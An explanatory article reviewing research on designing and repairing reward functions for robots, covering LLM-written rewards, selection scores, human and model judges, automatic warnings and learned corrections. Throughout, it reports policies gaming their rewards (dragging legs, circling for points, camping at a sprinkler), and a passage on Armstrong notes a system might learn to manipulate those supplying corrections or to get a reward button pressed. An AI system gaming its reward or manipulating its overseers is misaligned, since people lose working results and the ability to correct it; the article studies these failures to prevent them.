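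The researchers then added five simple choices to RDA to make ERA-U, which outranked every published method except REvolve without ever using the task score. They also tried checking whether each new reward gave more points to an expert's recorded run than to random movement, but the check rejected none of about 600 candidates. Capable models seem to get obvious comparisons right, so a check like this is little help in finding rewards that fail only on behavior nobody has recorded.

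### What the later rounds change

The gains shrank as the rounds went on. The researchers suggest this is because most of the rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. If they are right, extra rounds will do little to fix a fault that the reward doesn't measure, such as the slamming knees in the earlier example.

As further evidence, they measured the EPIC distance between each round's best reward and the reference reward. This distance is 0 when two rewards have the same best policies and about 0.7 when they are unrelated. On the robot-arm tasks, the rewards from Eureka, RDA and CARD were about 0.2 from the reference, and those from a fourth method about 0.3. Over five rounds, no method's average distance rose by more than 0.06. Across 40 combinations of method and task, the distance clearly fell in one and clearly rose in ten.

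So revision didn't bring the rewards closer to the one that people had written. The model may still have done more than adjust weights, because a reward can gain or lose whole terms and end up equally far from the human-written one. The distance also doesn't indicate whether the rewards were getting worse, since it had almost no correlation with how well the policies scored.

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from the one behind DrEureka, provides better evidence about weights. The team generated 200 rewards for an AI driver in the racing game. By changing only the weights, they could make nearly all of these rewards correlate almost perfectly with their best one. The search had apparently combined much the same terms throughout its four rounds and ten separate runs.

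To test whether bad weights explained the bad results, they then took the final rewards from two of the weaker runs, tuned the weights to match the best reward, and trained new drivers. One reward improved. With the other, the driver finished in better positions but collided more. The tuning used recordings from a single driver's training, and a new driver can end up in situations that those recordings don't contain, where two rewards that score the recordings similarly may give different scores.

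The BIRD paper also tests whether revising works better than starting with more candidates. The researchers gave Eureka a fixed number of candidates for the robot-arm tasks and split them into different numbers of rounds. With 80 candidates, a single round with no feedback did about as well as ten rounds of eight. With only 16 candidates, the number of rounds made no difference on most tasks, but a single round did worst on three of the harder ones. Feedback seems to help when the task is hard and the model has few attempts, but with enough attempts the model can do as well by chance.

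Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *MLREF* that systems such as Eureka have the model rewrite the whole reward each round, so a useful term from one round may be missing from the next, which they say causes large swings in performance between rounds. Unlike an engineer who keeps adding penalties, a model that rewrites everything could drop an old penalty while fixing something else, and the old fault could return.

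MLREF stores reward terms separately, and the language model can add, delete, modify or rewrite individual terms. After each round, the system discards versions that perform too far below the previous best. If none is good enough, it returns to the old set of terms and tells the model what failed. Liu and colleagues report that MLREF beat the best earlier methods by 25.2 percent on movement tasks and 6.6 percent on manipulation, with smaller swings between rounds. However, the system still uses the task score to decide whether a round has failed.

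### A score that prefers the worse gait

In the earlier five-behavior example, the engineer's three patches led to the wanted gait but lowered the robot's task return from 10 to 9.5, then 9, then 8. An automated system that selected rewards by task return would therefore reject all three patches. If it started with a well-patched reward, it would favor removing the penalties.

Something close to this happened to a real robot. In DrEureka's main experiment, the Go1 had to run forward at 2 meters per second. The selection score added up the following quantity over a run, where v is the robot's forward speed:

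exp(−(v − 2)² / 0.25)

Plain Eureka produced a reward for matching the target speed, with penalties for abrupt commands and body rotation. The reward did not depend on posture, joint limits or which parts of the robot touched the ground. In simulation, the robot ran at 1.83 meters per second with three of its feet and its hip dragging on the ground, but on the real track it fell face-first at the starting line.

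Ma and colleagues had expected trouble of this sort, because a simulated robot can often score higher by overworking its motors or moving unnaturally. They considered adding safety terms to the finished reward, but worried that these might dominate it and make the robot too cautious. Instead, they asked for safety in the original instructions, telling the language model that the robot should keep its torso level and about 34 centimeters off the ground, move its legs smoothly, and avoid its joint limits.

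The model responded with a reward that multiplies five terms, for speed, height, orientation, joint limits and smoothness. Each term is between 0 and 1, so the robot never loses points by staying up. A robot that stands perfectly still earns about 0.14 points per time step, while one that runs perfectly earns 1. This makes standing still much less attractive than under many of the rewards described earlier.

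In the paper's main comparison, the real robot's speed was 0 meters per second with plain Eureka and averaged 1.66 with DrEureka. But DrEureka also used domain randomization, which varies the simulator's physics during training so that the policy can work on a real robot. Other results in the paper separate the effects of the two changes.

| Reward | Domain randomization | Speed in simulation (m/s) | Speed on the real robot (m/s) |
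|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka, no safety request | None | 1.83 | 0 |
| DrEureka, safety requested | None | 1.70 | 1.21 |
| DrEureka, safety requested | Set by people | Not reported | 1.35 |
| DrEureka, safety requested | Set by the model | Not reported | 1.66 |
| Written by people | Set by people | Not reported | 1.32 |

The safety request alone took the robot from falling over to running at 1.21 meters per second. Randomization accounts for the rest of the gain. With the same human-designed randomization, the language model's reward and the human-written reward led to nearly the same speed.

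The evidence for the safety request is limited because the experiment compares only two finished rewards, one generated with the request and one without. Each reward was used to train several policies, but another Eureka search might have found a reward that produced a better gait. The experiment also didn't test adding safety terms afterward, so it doesn't show that this would have failed.

At a steady 1.83 meters per second, its simulated speed, the dragging robot would earn 0.89 per time step under the selection score, while the robot with the good gait, at 1.70, would earn 0.70. If both rewards had been candidates in the same round, the system would have kept the one that failed. The request for safety changed what the model wrote but not the selection score, so the safety terms presumably survived because the model put them in most of its candidates.

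The rotation penalty may have helped cause the dragging, if dragging was a good way to keep the body from rotating. But nobody trained the robot without that penalty to find out, so it is hard to attribute the dragging to it. The simpler explanation is that nothing in the reward or the selection score discouraged dragging.

A selection score can also be biased against individual penalties. MLREF scores each reward term partly by the correlation between its value and task performance during training. In the yoga-ball log, the total penalty for abrupt commands grew as the robot improved, mostly because the robot stayed on the ball longer and accumulated more of it. The term's correlation with the task score was −0.99. Judged by that figure alone, the term would appear harmful, although increasing it in the next round coincided with smoother movement and longer runs. MLREF also has the language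 model rate each term's importance, which could keep the penalty in the reward, but only if the rating is high enough.

### People and models as judges

People can check for bad behavior that a task score doesn't measure. Two BIRD researchers rated 257 video clips of trained policies on whether the robot completed the task and, for most clips, how natural it looked. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark's scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

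| Tasks | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Simple bodies | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Patient care | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Humanoid | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The humanoid's score was too high, as with the nine high-scoring but unnatural policies described earlier. In patient care, people judged the policies too generously because the video often didn't show whether a tool was touching its target. The care policy described earlier, which pressed painfully hard on a patient's arm, did well under the reference reward but poorly under the simulator's separate reward for patients' preferences. None of the six methods used that second reward to select candidates.

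The raters were two authors who knew the study's purpose but not which method had produced each clip, and they may not judge as other people would. They agreed closely on completion (correlation 0.83) but less well on naturalness (0.54). Of the 75 clips that the raters thought had largely completed the task, 11 looked clearly unnatural, and the problem varied a lot by task. All the clips came from rewards that language models had written, so the ratings can't show whether people would have written better ones.

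The paper doesn't compare clips from successive rounds, either. It shows that searches can end with high-scoring policies that move badly, but not whether revision introduced those faults, failed to remove them, or replaced other faults with them.

Replacing human raters with a model introduces new errors. Claude Opus 5's ratings were about as close to the benchmark score as people's on poor policies, but on the best policies its average error was about 0.42, while people's stayed near 0.23. A search that relies on the model's ratings may therefore have trouble telling a good policy from a very good one. The model also rated some clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, which the researchers noticed only when they looked at the clips themselves.

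The Gran Turismo project tested the effect of removing people from the revision process. Ma and colleagues had no numerical selection score. They asked for a driver that would "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". In each round of the full system, GPT-4o wrote ten rewards, and a filter selected five for training. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained drivers in pairs, using video and driving data. A researcher gave written feedback on the winner, and GPT-4o revised the winner's reward. After four rounds, the team trained a final driver for longer.

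They ran the full system ten times. They also tried a version that trained one candidate per round, as Text2Reward does, and a version in which a language model supplied the feedback.

| Version | Candidates trained per round | Source of feedback | Runs that met the conduct thresholds | Runs with better average finishes than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 5 | A person | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
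| One candidate | 1 | A person | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| No human feedback | 5 | A language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

A gap of 10 to 3 would rarely arise by chance. Poor choice of winners probably wasn't the main cause, since both the full system and the version without human feedback chose them the same way. GPT-4.1 also agreed with human judges on 74 percent of pairs, close to the 79 percent agreement among people. With video alone, its agreement fell to 63 percent, so it depended heavily on the driving data. A judge can pick the best of five drivers without explaining what that driver still does wrong, and the reward's author needs that explanation to write a patch.

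The comparison isn't entirely fair to GPT-4o. It was told to describe the driving without saying whether anything was good or bad, so it had to work out the faults for itself. A prompt asking for a list of faults might have worked better, and newer models might have too. The human feedback also came from one person who knew the project well.

The conduct thresholds also have gaps. They limit the time a driver spends touching other cars and the time it spends off the track. Each limit is set by the worst of five GT Sophy agents, which the team had trained on its hand-written penalties. The researchers added the off-track limit to the test because some drivers had gained an advantage by taking illegal shortcuts. A driver that blocked others without touching them would still pass, although testers had found aggressive blocking to be one of GT Sophy's faults.

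All 200 generated rewards had terms for collisions, leaving the track and making progress, but only seven penalized overtaking while off the track. That penalty may have been added in response to the shortcuts. Without a round-by-round account of the driving, we can't say whether it worked or what the drivers did next.

### Automatic warnings

Software can also check for signs of misbehavior and give the model the type of fault to fix. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, tried this mainly in small grid worlds, where an agent has to complete tasks such as finding a key, opening a door and reaching a goal. In one case, the model gave the agent 0.02 points for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles collecting points and reached the goal only about 5 percent of the time.

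Their system briefly trains an agent on each new reward and checks the results. If the agent earns more than 0.5 points on average but succeeds less than 20 percent of the time, the system warns the language model that the agent may be exploiting the reward. The model then revises the reward, up to three times. Each revision is meant to remove this specific kind of failure, so the system patches rewards without a person in the loop.

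The rule failed on Half-Cheetah and Hopper, two simulated robots that move forward. These tasks have no definition of success, so the recorded success rate was always zero, while the reward was around 2,000. The system warned of reward hacking in every round without evidence of it, and the model kept removing terms that had been helping. On Half-Cheetah, the revised rewards had an average return of 2,040, compared with 2,190 for rewards that the model wrote once and never revised. That difference is well within the variation between runs, so the harm may have been small.

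A new rule that checked whether returns were falling stopped the false warnings but produced no reliable improvement. False warnings may also have occurred in the grid worlds. When the researchers turned off the warning about exploitation in KeyCorridor, one of the harder tasks, average success rose from 71 to 100 percent. That comparison used only three runs per version, and results on this task varied widely.

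Revision appeared to help a great deal when the warnings suited the task. The table shows success rates on two grid tasks for which Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the rewards.

| How the reward was written | DoorKey (8×8) | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| No added reward | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| Written once | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Revised using only the training results | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revised using the results and a fixed list of common faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
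| Revised using the results, the list and specific warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Telling the model only that the results were poor helped little. Most of the improvement came with the list of common faults, which was the same for every reward. The specific warnings may have helped further, but the remaining differences could be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues then described the environment more fully and gave the model the list before it wrote its first reward. They tested three models on both tasks, comparing each first attempt with the revised version. Revision changed the success rate by −5.6 to +15.7 percentage points, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A first attempt by Claude Opus 5 already succeeded 91 percent of the time on DoorKey and 84 percent on KeyCorridor.

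Much of the apparent benefit of finding and fixing faults may therefore have come from knowing which faults to expect. DrEureka's safety request similarly described a good gait before the search began. For a new walking robot, such a request could start with the quantities that most recent rewards already measure. It would still miss faults peculiar to a particular robot, such as Olaf's overheating neck, unless someone anticipated them or the tests measured them.

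## Learning the correction from human comparisons

An engineer or language model writing a penalty has to specify the behavior to penalize. An alternative is to show a system examples of behavior people object to and have it infer what else they would object to.

### Inferring the rule behind the patches

Armstrong proposed this in *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*. Suppose people have told an AI not to break vases, not to vacuum the cat, not to use bleach on paintings and not to obey orders from drunk people. Armstrong hoped a system could infer from such a list of patches that it also shouldn't imprison small children. He leaves open whether this is possible, and whether the system might instead learn to manipulate the people who supply the patches.

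Learning from comparisons is difficult because many rules fit any list of examples. A commenter under the post argues that neural networks tend to learn simple rules, which would help with the vases, because "don't break vases" is simpler than a rule about white ones. Another replies that this helps only when the rule people want is the simpler one. If people give rewards by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may be the simplest rule that fits, even though nobody wants the system to learn it. Similarly, if an engineer rejects only clips of a walking robot moving badly and accepts only clips of it standing, the simplest rule is "don't move".

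Armstrong later commented that the post was out of date. In *Value generalisation 2* (2026), Armstrong accepts that enough examples of correct value judgments might eventually teach an AI to generalize, but says the approach "has failed to date". *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 2026) proposes explicitly building in the ability to generalize. The system would have to notice that a situation differs from its training in a way that matters, choose which features to judge it by, and reach a good decision. This is still a research plan, though Armstrong points to intermediate results. In one, an algorithm learned to distinguish tanks from darkness, even though the pictures of tanks had been taken on a cloudy day.

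But Armstrong wants a system that can extend human values to situations nobody has encountered. An engineer training a walking robot needs only a reward that reflects which of the robot's movements people dislike.

### Repairing a reward round by round

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill try something closer to this in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, starts with a reward that a person has written and a reference policy, which could be an old controller or a policy trained to imitate a few demonstrations. The reference policy doesn't have to be good. Each round has four steps:

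1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Record several runs of the new policy and several of the reference policy.
3. Pair each new run with each reference run, and ask a person which run in each pair is better.
4. Fit a correction to all the answers collected so far, and add it to the original reward.

The reward for the next round is

r_next(s, a, s′) = r_proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

Here s is the current state, a is the action, s′ is the next state, r_proxy is the original reward, and g is the correction. A neural network computes g, which starts at zero and can become positive or negative. The system refits g from scratch in every round, so the reward has a single correction however many rounds there have been.

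To fit g, the system assumes that a person prefers run 1 to run 2 with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−[r(run 1) − r(run 2)]))

where r(run) is the total reward for the run, with later rewards discounted. A lead of 1 point means a 73 percent chance of winning the comparison. Standard preference learning looks for the reward that makes the observed answers most likely. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues minimize a loss with two extra terms:

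loss = L_pref + λ₁ · average of [g(run 1)² + g(run 2)²] + λ₂ · average of g(preferred run)²

L_pref is the standard loss. The first average discourages any correction to pairs that the original reward already ranks correctly. The second covers pairs that it ranks wrongly. Suppose the original reward gives 10 points to a run that vibrates and 3 to a reference run that stands still, and the person prefers standing. The system could fix the ranking by raising the standing run by 8 points or lowering the vibrating run by 8. The last term adds 64λ₂ to the loss for raising the standing run and nothing for lowering the vibrating run, so the fit favors lowering rewards that were wrongly high.

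This design is one-sided because rewards usually go wrong by giving too many points for something undesirable. To allow for the opposite flaw in the original reward, the weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows.

In the earlier five-behavior example, suppose that the reference policy stands still, that the engineer prefers standing to vibrating, hopping or dragging a leg, and that each correction affects only the behavior compared. The first round lowers the score for vibrating, and the robot hops. The second lowers the score for hopping, and the robot drags a leg. The third lowers the score for dragging, and the wanted gait scores highest. The hand-written penalties also took three rounds and led to hopping and then dragging. But they cut the wanted gait from 8 points to 6.8, whereas here it keeps all 8, so the 7-point shuffle that beat it after those penalties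 would lose.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that if the trained policy is the same in two successive rounds, it does at least as well as the reference policy by the person's true standards. The main assumptions are strong:

- **Noiseless preferences based on regret.** The person always prefers the run with less regret, which is the true reward that the robot's choices gave up compared with the best possible ones.
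- **Full coverage.** The recorded runs include every run that either policy could produce, and the person compares every pair.
- **A consistent reward.** The corrected reward agrees with every answer so far.
- **Complete optimization.** Training finds the best policy for the corrected reward.

The trained policy is optimal under the corrected reward, so its runs have no regret and can't rank below any reference run. If the policy hasn't changed since the previous round, the person has already compared all its runs with the reference runs, and the corrected reward agrees with those answers. The person must therefore consider each of its runs at least as good as every reference run, so the policy is at least as good on average. If the policy has just changed, the person hasn't compared its runs yet, and the argument doesn't apply.

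The theorem doesn't guarantee that the policy will ever stop changing. Under these assumptions, one clumsy run by the new policy and one better run by the reference are enough to force another change. A rejected policy can't be selected again, because the reward has to stay consistent with the earlier comparisons. With a finite number of policies, the process would eventually run out of ones worse than the reference. But a robot has unlimited slightly different gaits, so the process could keep producing new bad ones.

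The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the final policy is optimal. If the engineer in the five-behavior example thought hopping was better than standing, the process would stop at hopping. The engineer would prefer the hop to the reference in every comparison, and the original reward already ranks them that way, so nothing would prompt a correction and the wanted gait would never appear. The paper gives its own small example in which the method gets stuck like this.

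A second set of theorems does cover progress toward the best policy, for a version of the method that sometimes compares other pairs of policies, chosen to reduce uncertainty the most. If the true return is a weighted sum of known features, the total shortfall over T rounds grows at most roughly in proportion to √T. The upper limit on the average shortfall per round therefore falls about tenfold when the number of rounds grows a hundredfold. The researchers checked this on random problems with six states and 729 policies, over 50,000 rounds. They had to use a much narrower margin of uncertainty than the theorem requires, or the method would never have ruled out any policy. They didn't use this version in their main experiments, where finding the most informative pair would have been intractable.

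### Four tasks without a robot

The main experiments used simulated people, who chose between runs with some randomness but were more likely to choose the one with the higher true reward. Three of the tasks also appeared in the earlier experiments on flawed rewards and growing capability.

| Task | Flaw in the original reward | What the policy learned | Reference policy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
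| Pandemic rules | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | Strict lockdowns even with few infections | Imitates real governments | 6,241 |
| Insulin doses | Puts the cost of treatment first | Saves money at the expense of health | Imitates a few runs of a simple controller | 1,521 |
| Highway traffic | Rewards average speed | Blocks the on-ramp | Imitates a few runs of simulated human driving | 361 |
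| Watering tomatoes in a grid | Counts tomatoes as watered when the agent stands at a sprinkler | Stays at the sprinkler | Waters only some of the tomatoes | 361 |

As in the robot cases, the reward in these tasks is mostly sensible but leads to a policy that nobody wants. However, none of these tasks involves a legged robot or a robot arm.

After two updates, Reward Repair outperformed every other method on three tasks and matched the best one on traffic. Its final policies outperformed the reference policy on all four tasks. The original results used three random seeds per method. The researchers later added six more, but ran them for fewer rounds on most tasks. With nine seeds, Reward Repair was significantly better than each of the other methods in at least one round on every task except traffic, and none was significantly better than Reward Repair after the first round of comparisons.

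The rival methods often got worse as they received more comparisons. In the tomato task, for example, one rival learned its whole reward from comparisons. After 1,800 of them, it had learned that runs with more visits to tomatoes were better, so it gave points for every visit. The agent then stayed at one tomato, although only the first visit waters it. An engineer who stopped collecting comparisons at that point would have ended up with this policy, and would have needed to check the true reward or watch the agent closely to notice the problem.

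The extra terms in the loss mattered too. With the standard loss, Reward Repair's correction raised the reward for whatever the reference policy did. The agent copied the reference policy's route to a few tomatoes and never explored the rest of the grid.

The loss assumes that the original reward is too generous, but Reward Repair also worked when the reward was too harsh on the wanted behavior, as in overcorrection. When the researchers subtracted points for three of the tomato squares that the agent should visit, the method still reached nearly the best possible score but needed more comparisons. On the traffic task, it took one round to fix a reward that was missing its term for speed. The method might therefore also help with a robot that stands still, though nobody has tried it.

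The method needs an original reward with some useful information. When the researchers replaced the written reward with a random neural network, the method did poorly on the tomato task. A random reference policy, though, worked about as well as the usual one. With a random reference policy, the convergence theorem guarantees only performance at least as good as random actions, which is a very weak guarantee for a walking robot.

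To test the repaired rewards, the researchers trained new policies on them with different random seeds. These did nearly as well as possible on the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks. When the researchers trained for longer than they had during the repair, the traffic policy stayed about as good and the pandemic policy improved, but the insulin policy eventually got worse. This is a case of reopening in which only the length of training changed. The researchers recommend training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair. This is sensible, but it means the reward is known to work only with that amount of optimization.

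### A robot arm and two simulated walkers

The closest work on robots is *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025), which also adds a learned correction to an existing reward but uses the standard preference loss and no reference policy. People, or a program standing in for them, compare short segments of the robot's own behavior. The correction network receives the original reward's value as an extra input. Its output stays between −1 and 1, and the researchers rescale the original reward to a similar size. The correction can therefore change the reward gap between two behaviors by at most 2 points per time step, which could be too little if the original reward strongly favors the wrong one.

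Most of the tasks used a simulated robot arm. On two of them, pressing a button and unlocking a door, policies trained only on the original rewards succeeded at most 60 percent of the time, and adding the correction raised this to 100 percent. The method was also less sensitive to wrong answers than learning a reward from comparisons alone. When 10 percent of the answers on the button task were wrong, starting from a hand-written reward gave a success rate of 98.8 percent, compared with 16 percent for learning from scratch. With 15 percent wrong, the success rates were 46 and 2.3 percent.

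Two tasks used simulated robots, one with two legs and one with four. The hand-written reward depended only on how upright the torso was, so the correction had to supply the whole incentive to walk. It learned to do this from 500 comparisons for the two-legged robot and 1,000 for the four-legged one. A similar omission left Cassie standing still. Here the correction supplied the missing incentive by raising rewards, which the loss in Reward Repair discourages. But a program made the comparisons using the benchmark's own reward, and Cao and colleagues scored the results with that same reward, so nobody checked whether the gaits looked natural.

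In one experiment, five volunteers supplied the comparisons, answering 400 questions in total about a simulated arm opening a window. The corrected reward led to faster learning and more success than learning from scratch. The volunteers could see each segment's total reward on the screen "as a soft reference", which may have made their answers more consistent than judgments from video alone.

The researchers also trained policies in simulation with computer-generated preferences, then tested them on a real Franka Panda arm. When the task was to pick up a block and move it to a target, the policy with the corrected reward succeeded 95 percent of the time after 800,000 training steps, while the policy that learned from comparisons alone never succeeded. On two easier tasks, both ended up succeeding at least 90 percent of the time.

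Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared their own method with this one, which did badly on the tomato task. The original reward sent the agent straight to the sprinkler, so every comparison was between two trips there. The trips that passed more tomatoes were preferred, so the correction raised the reward for the few squares along those routes, and the agent never visited the top half of the grid. The researchers suspect this correction method works on robot arms because the original rewards there already move the arm toward its goal.

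That can't be the whole explanation, because Cao and colleagues also tested the method with a reward whose sign was reversed, and the robot still learned the task every time. The correction network could apparently learn that low values of the reversed reward went with good behavior. A reversed reward may be easier to correct than one that leads the agent into a dead end, since the sprinkler kept the agent from producing the runs that would have exposed the problem.

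### What a learned correction covers

A penalty on foot slip applies whenever a foot slips, even in gaits that nobody has seen. A learned correction is instead fitted to the runs that people compared, so in other situations its value depends on how the network extrapolates. But the engineer doesn't have to put the fault into words, which helps when the fault is a matter of style.

A correction can still address only faults that a person notices and that the network's inputs reveal. People comparing ordinary videos would not see the motors in Olaf's neck overheating, and a network that received only joint positions and speeds could not detect it. People would probably also miss painful pressure on a patient's arm. For faults like these, a sensor and a hand-written penalty are simpler and more reliable.

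The correction may also have learned the wrong feature. Armstrong gives the example of an image classifier trained on wolves photographed in snow, which then mistakes any picture with a light background for a wolf. If a robot drags its leg only when turning left, the correction might lower the reward for left turns, and the robot would then avoid turning left.

This makes it hard to say how well a learned correction would deal with substitutes that nobody has compared. If the network learned from a few vibrating and hopping gaits that the body should stay steady, it might lower the score of another unsteady gait before the robot tried it. That would be a small version of what Armstrong hoped for, but neither project tested it directly. Reward Repair relies mainly on the next round, when the person compares the new policy's substitute behavior with the reference. The good results after two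 updates show that these tasks needed few such rounds, but not whether this was because the correction generalized or because the rewards had few loopholes.

Human comparisons are also less useful for terrain they don't cover. *Suppose that we knew that superintelligent AI was to be developed within six months*, an earlier post, suggests that learning restrictions from examples is safer for preventing unusual actions than for guiding an AI in unusual situations, because people can give many examples of ordinary good behavior. By the same reasoning, comparisons on flat floors might teach a robot not to hop there but would teach it little about crossing a moving bridge.

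### What the comparisons cost

To patch a reward by hand, an engineer watches a few runs, writes a line of code and perhaps spends several rounds adjusting its weight. Reward Repair used between 361 and 6,241 comparisons per round. At ten seconds each, those would take a person between one and 17 hours. The researchers simulated the answers because collecting so many from experts would have cost too much.

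The 361 comparisons come from 19 runs of each policy, so a person could settle them all by ranking the 38 runs from best to worst. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) explores such rankings for a simulated robot arm. Even so, a sample of 19 runs is far from the full coverage that the convergence theorem assumes. Just 1,000 recorded segments form 499,500 possible pairs.

Careless answers would also reduce the benefit. On the tomato task, Reward Repair did about as well when the answers were slightly noisier, but got worse with twice the noise. At that level, people would correctly judge only 75 percent of the time a pair they had previously judged correctly 90 percent of the time. The two BIRD raters agreed only moderately about naturalness, so comparisons of style may well be noisy.

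*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) collects human judgments through interventions instead. A person takes over when a robot arm is doing badly, so they have to watch the robot but don't have to answer separate questions. If the system had valued the robot's own action above the person's, it uses the difference to lower its value estimates for the movements that led up to the takeover. This correction can only lower values, whereas the loss in Reward Repair favors lowering rewards but can also raise them.

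*CoRe* (2026) uses a vision-language model, which can interpret images and text, instead of people to compare videos of a robot arm. It uses the model's preferences both to revise a written reward and to learn a correction to it. This makes comparisons easier to collect, but the correction can be only as good as the model's judgments of movement. Claude Opus 5's ratings of simulated robots were least accurate for the best policies, which an engineer would need it to compare after a few successful rounds.
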